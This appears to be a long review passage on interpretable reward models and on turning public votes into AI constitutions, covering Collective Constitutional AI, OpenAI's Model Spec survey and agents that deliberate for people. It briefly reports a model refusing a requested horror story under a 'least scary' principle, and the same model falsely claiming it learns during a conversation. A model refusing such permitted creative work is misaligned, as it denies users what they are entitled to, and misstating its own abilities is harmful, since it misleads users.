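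In an experiment with 20 experts on a larger mixture of public preference data, a language model described each expert from its top prompts, for example as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A second language model judged which new prompts fitted each description. The correlation between these judgments and the router's weights averaged 0.38, compared with 0.29 without the added terms. For one expert, described as a specialist in software engineering advice, the correlation was −0.19. Five human raters found the groups of prompts more coherent than those from the other models, but did not rate the descriptions significantly higher.

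### Do the parts do what their labels say?

An expert labelled "cooking" should be better than the others at judging answers about cooking. The last column of the table shows an expert's accuracy in its own category minus the average accuracy of all five experts in that category. The advantage of 5.6 points is evidence of specialisation, but the labels can still mislead. In the one run that Wang, Mu and colleagues report in detail, the fiction expert was the most accurate on fiction, at 68.3%, but also on academic questions (69.5%) and professional ones (68.8%), where the router gave it only about a quarter of the weight. Its label describes where the router uses it most, so a reader would wrongly infer that it is good only at fiction.

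A stronger test is to change an expert's weight and see how the model's choices change. Wang, Mu and colleagues used a dataset in which the preferred answer reverses with the criterion, for instance from clarity to creativity. They trained ten experts with the criterion stated in the prompt, then removed the criterion and raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. Putting all the weight on that expert corrected more than 60% of the choices that were wrong before the change in weight. Giving more weight to a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so only part of the effect comes from identifying the right expert.

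### Can a developer recombine them?

A developer can adapt the model to a new user by freezing the experts and retraining only the router. Wang, Mu and colleagues tried this with 50 comparisons per "user". Each of the seven "users" represented one quality, such as humour, scientific rigour or factual accuracy, and always preferred the answer with more of it. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%. With experts trained on the ordinary loss, it rose by 9.6 points, to 53.5%.

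The larger gain is less impressive because most of these users wanted the opposite of what the model had learned. On five of the seven qualities, an ordinary single-score model was right less than half the time, and on creativity only 18.5% of the time. Reversing its choices on those five would have given an average accuracy of 72.6%, and 50 comparisons are usually enough to show that a model's choices need reversing. The specialised experts did better when the test was repeated on a different underlying reward model, reaching 80.2%, while reversing the single score would have given 75.3%. So the experts can do more than reverse a preference, but the extra gain is much less than 25 points.

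Another test simulated five people, each with a random weighting of ten existing reward models. Adaptation raised accuracy by 2.5 points to 94.1%, but lowered it by 0.7 points for the ordinary experts. Using a single score for everyone already achieved 92.4%. None of these tests adapted the model to a real person, and gains on simulated people have shrunk before when researchers tested real people.

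The researchers also trained small language models on two of the adapted rewards. On 200 prompts, a language model judging creativity chose the adapted version 53% of the time and the unadapted one 45.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Does legibility cost accuracy?

The answer depends on what the legible model replaces. The next table shows how often each model predicted the preferred answer in four settings.

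| Data and size of the underlying model | One score | Experts, ordinary loss | Experts, three added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, 3 billion parameters | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Public mixture, 3 billion | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Public mixture, 8 billion | 82.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| LMArena, 3 billion | 64.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

Models with legible experts were between 0 and 2.7 points less accurate than models with ordinary experts. Most developers use a model that gives a single score, and compared with that, legible experts lost at most half a point in three of the four settings. In the fourth, LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbots' answers, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but switching to ordinary experts accounted for 3.5 of those points.

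When making the model legible lowers its accuracy, the term that keeps the experts uncorrelated seems to be the cause. In single runs on the Reddit data with the other two terms already in place, adding this one raised purity from 43% to 86% and lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the loss to the router, which often failed to pick the best expert for academic and professional questions. That explanation fits the case of the fiction expert. Their breakdown of the loss by category does not reliably support it, because the breakdown implies an overall loss of about 4 points for a run in which they report a loss of 0.9.

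### When the router's weights mislead

The descriptions in these experiments come from prompts alone, so they show which questions an expert handles but not which answers it scores highly. A large weight also doesn't mean that an expert determined the outcome. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.7 and scores the first of two answers higher by 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and scores the second higher by 1. The second answer's weighted total is then higher by 0.23.

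The same research group published a correction in August 2026, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). It measures each expert's contribution to a decision by multiplying its weight by its score gap:

$$c_k=\alpha_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big|$$

In the example, the contributions are 0.07 and 0.3. To describe an expert, a language model now reads the ten pairs of answers to which that expert contributed most, and which answer the expert favoured in each. Training applies the three added terms to the contributions instead of the router's weights and the score gaps.

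On the Reddit data, the researchers chose examples to represent each expert and checked how often the expert preferred the same answer as the whole model. When they chose examples by the router's weight, using a model trained for that method, the two agreed 57.6% of the time, not much better than chance. Choosing by contribution, using a model trained for that method, raised agreement to 93.4%. Choosing by weight on this second model gave 77.9% agreement, so the change in training accounts for more than half of the improvement.

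Some of the agreement is built into the method, because an expert with a very large contribution usually determines the result. A more independent test is to remove the expert and see whether the decision changes. On the chosen examples, removal changed 1.3% of decisions with the earlier method and 7.9% with the corrected one. The gain came from the training, since removal changed 8.3% of the corrected model's decisions even on examples chosen by weight. But the corrected model was less accurate than the earlier one, by 1.8 points on the Reddit data and 0.9 on the public mixture.

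The new descriptions at least concern preferences. One Reddit expert favours "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", a taste people could recognise and argue about. But on the public mixture, three of the 20 experts got an identical description about following the requested output format.

### Features, named concepts and edited answers

A sparse autoencoder, which can give a reward model finer parts than a handful of experts, is a network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that takes these features from halfway through a language model and adds them up using learned weights. Anyone can look up which features raised an answer's score and change a feature's weight.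 The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, slightly above the 71.8 of an ordinary reward model nearly twice its size. But when Wang, Mu and colleagues trained SARM on the public mixture, its accuracy was 75.7%, almost 8 points below that of a single-score model.

SARM's features are also harder to read than the design suggests. The largest version has about 65,000 features, and 192 of them can be active for a single answer. A language model described one feature as "ethical considerations", but the feature also responds to the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

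*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the dataset instead of the reward model. The autoencoder takes the difference between the embeddings of two answers and describes it with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, leaving about a third of that improvement unexplained.

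A developer can also choose the parts in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, the reward depends only on scores for named concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and weights them according to the prompt. Each concept needs its own labels, so the method selects the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model learned the concepts faster with these labels than with randomly chosen ones, and predicted overall preferences about equally well. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the honesty score, for example, reflects GPT-4o's judgment of honesty.

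A reward model's total score can still be hard to interpret when its parts are named. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, combines scores for named qualities. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measures how closely a model's reward follows each of six concepts, such as confidence and agreement, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). ArmoRM's highest result was 0.08, compared with 0.34 for Skywork, an ordinary reward model with no named parts. This may be because ArmoRM changes the weights on its scores from prompt to prompt, so no single direction can capture its reward.

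*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a language model to explain its scores. Given two answers, the explainer proposes a feature that the higher-scoring one has and the other lacks, such as ordered steps. Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The paper trains the explainer on explanations that passed. On one reward model, fewer than half (48.4%) of the trained explainer's explanations for new pairs passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

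Testing a reward model with these edits requires only its scores, so an outside auditor could do it without seeing the model's parameters. An auditor could also use the edits to test the descriptions of experts and features, most of which rest on correlations.

### What a model rewards and whose preferences it holds

None of the experts in these studies represents a group of people. The cooking expert may have learned the tastes of people who vote in cooking forums, but where those voters disagreed, the dataset recorded only which comment did better. The router also gets no information about who is asking. All 100 annotators in the running example judge answers to the same prompt, so the router would give the same weights for all of them, and the 45 people who rank A last would have no expert of their own. A reward model could therefore follow the majority on every topic even if each topic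 had an expert that was easy to interpret.

Retraining the router for each user would personalize the weights, but the user might not find them meaningful. When Wang, Mu and colleagues adapted the router to someone who values innovativeness, the expert that gained the most weight was one for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. They consider such associations plausible, but a user who looked up what the system had inferred about them would probably disagree.

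Methods that keep track of people have the opposite weakness, in that they don't clearly show which qualities are rewarded. Publishing a jury's makeup shows whose judgments count, but not what the predicted jurors reward. Reward Basis Decomposition separates a shared direction from personal ones, but Eldagla and colleagues could only loosely match the shared direction to named qualities.

Movva and colleagues showed on Community Alignment that readable features and annotator identifiers can be used together. They let each feature's effect vary between annotators and estimated how much it varied. Most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, a minority that a description of the average reward would leave out. No other feature divided people nearly as much.

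Movva and colleagues then personalised only this feature. With 16 conversations from each person, predictions of that person's other choices improved by about one percentage point on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues had found none on the same dataset when they fitted a whole personal direction for each annotator. A single number per person is much easier to learn, and a user can understand and correct a setting for lists or paragraphs. The developer also chooses which features to personalise and could leave out political ones. For outsiders, the most useful thing to publish might be a table of each feature's average effect and its spread across annotators. This requires no personal data beyond a random number for each annotator.

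## Aggregating written principles instead of comparisons

In most readable reward models, someone labels each part after training by working out what it has learned. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a developer instead starts by writing a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these AI judgments, and the rest resembles ordinary RLHF.

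A written constitution still requires aggregation because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it is made by combining people's preferences about principles. Anthropic's employees chose the principles for its chatbot Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried asking the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe the model they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* was the first language model trained on principles chosen by the public.

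### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. This requirement probably skewed the sample towards people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition.

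Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements using Polis, an online deliberation platform. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Participants' submissions | 1,127 statements |
| After moderation | 275 statements |
| After selection by votes | 95 distinct ideas |
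| After merging and rewording | 75 principles |

Moderators at the Collective Intelligence Project removed more statements than the voters did. The moderators cut duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Polis then looked for groups of people who voted alike. It placed each participant on a plane using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which voting patterns differ most, and sorted the points into clusters. It found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Each statement $s$ received a score for group-aware consensus:

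$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This score multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agrees with the statement. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, it is 0.57, even though about 83% of all participants agree.

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two texts to be comparable, and feared that a model might not train well on a much longer one. This set the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agree. With three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% agreement in each.

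Chance probably determined which side of the cut-off some statements fell on. A typical participant voted on about one statement in eight, so if the votes were evenly spread, each statement got only about 45 votes from the smaller group. In a sample of that size, a true agreement rate of 85% could easily appear as 80% or 90%. The median score, 0.70, was just below the cut-off.

Finally, the researchers merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Every principle that passed had the same weight in training, however many people supported it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the project, concedes that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

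### What the selection rule removes

Two of the statements that failed for lack of support across the groups were direct opposites. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' own starting list. They had marked eight statements on that list as potentially controversial, and only one of these, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final text. Statements about protecting free speech, prioritising marginalised communities and supporting democracy have none. (Others, such as "AI should have emotion", failed because few people in either group agreed.)

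In the running example, suppose the 55 people and the 45 people form the two groups and vote on which answers the AI should prefer. "Prefer B to C" scores 1 because everyone agrees with it. "Prefer A to B" and "prefer B to A" both score 0 because each has no support in one of the groups. The constitution would therefore rule out C but give no guidance on choosing between A and B. The grader would still have to choose between them, and its choice would depend on its earlier training rather than on public input.

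The rule is stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is accurate when the clustering doesn't detect a minority. If the same 10% of people object to a statement for the same reason but are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. But people can agree on a principle and disagree about which answer satisfies it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Few people would vote against the principle that a chatbot should be kind or truthful, yet annotators often take opposite sides when they judge actual answers.

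### How the trained model differed

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The two texts shared about half their concepts. The public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
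| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points come from human raters' choices between models, and a lead of 22 means winning about 53% of the time. (The paper calls the last row "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so even the direction of this small difference is uncertain.)

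The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the drop was particularly large for disability. Huang and colleagues link that drop to the principle on accessibility. The test includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the principles about admitting uncertainty may also have helped.

On opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans across the political spectrum. This is probably because the public model declined to give opinions more often. Participants had asked for the chatbot to be impartial, which is different from giving each view as often as people hold it.

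### Who interprets a principle

Once people have voted on written principles, the grader can judge any number of answers without further human labels, although the project still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. Anyone can read the 75 principles and object to one, which is much harder to do with the scattered choices of crowdworkers. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and their code, so an outsider can change the cut-off and see which principles are added or dropped.

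But a principle's wording doesn't determine how the grader will interpret it. One public principle favours the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threatening machines, not horror fiction, but nobody asked them which they meant.

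Principles can also conflict. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that more data made it smarter. That answer fits a principle about showing improvement, but it misleads users because the model's knowledge doesn't change during a conversation. The constitution also calls for truthfulness, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. They chose test prompts to bring out differences, so these examples show what can happen, not how often. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle.

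Developers have discretion too. Anthropic's first versions of both models responded to "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful answers, because the training data rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Someone who read all 75 principles in the constitution would not know that this weight existed.

### Public views on OpenAI's Model Spec

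The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They did not vote on rules, unlike Anthropic's participants, who had voted without seeing how a chatbot would apply them.

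A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some minority could agree with the model much less often than the 80% average. In the running example, a model that ranks the answers A, B, C agrees with 70% of all pairwise preferences, but this combines all the preferences of the group of 55 with only a third of those of the group of 45.

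The 80% also depends on how the model interprets the document, which OpenAI calls "inherently underspecified". Different readers could produce different rankings when applying a rule that the chatbot should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

Researchers and a reasoning model each looked for patterns in how the rankings disagreed with the Model Spec and drafted amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company published the participants' data, so outsiders can look for proposals it missed, but it didn't ask participants whether the final amendments matched what they had meant. It focused on widely shared preferences and left disagreement among participants for later research, though it raised the possibility of several default behaviours reflecting different values. Anthropic's trial had also kept widely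 shared views, but it selected them with a formula that outsiders could recompute.

Company staff remained the main authors of the 2026 documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic employees and several Claude models as authors, and Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts but mentions no public vote. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries, according to Newsroom America's report on the October version, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The 2025 survey may therefore have influenced the Model Spec only through the changes OpenAI chose to adopt.

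Both companies now rely more on the model's judgment. Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It acknowledges that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Relying on judgment may help a model avoid mistakes like refusing to write a horror story, but it leaves more disputed cases to the model and makes it harder for outsiders to predict the model's behaviour from the written principles.

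Some critics think certain principles should not be put to a vote. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people often reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes. It proposes fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let values vary beyond those. The American participants largely chose these standards themselves, since their constitution calls for answers that are truthful, law-abiding and "as smart as possible". The proposal would matter more for pseudoscience, where OpenAI's participants and the Model Spec diverged. It would do less to settle disputes over political or sexual content, because many of them are about values rather than facts.

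### Agents that deliberate for people

People don't have time to discuss how every principle applies to every new case. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it for them. Each agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts and revises the policy.

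In a first test with simulated people, the agents wrote rules for governing large groups of AI agents and agreed at the earliest possible round in every discussion. Of 1,000 final policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they had not joined. General wording made agreement easy, as it had in the public constitution. To force a conflict, the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, including detecting deepfakes and punishing people who post them.

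A study with 746 Americans used this budget task. Each participant tried three processes in random order: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively on a 10-point scale. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

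The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants completed after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for their side-by-side comparison of the three processes and 40% for their ratings during the discussions. In direct participation, each person talked with four AI agents rather than with other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried.

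A separate experiment with simulated people measured each agent's influence by how close the group's final budget $q$ came to the budget $p$ that its person wanted:

$$\text{similarity}=100-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the percentages for priority $i$. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and if they spoke later. Telling them to argue more analytically made no difference.

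These effects are large compared with the benefit of being represented at all. In a repeat of the experiment with only Google's Gemini models, a group's budget was on average 6.2 points closer to a member's wishes than other groups' budgets were. Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words gained about 3.4 points over one told to write five. Stating preferences in numbers added another 2.5 points.

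If people can write their own agents' instructions, those who know which instructions work will have more say. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of this kind. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same limited number of turns, to use at any point, but haven't tested this. To find out whose views shaped a policy, an outsider would need the final text, the agents' instructions and the order in which the agents spoke.
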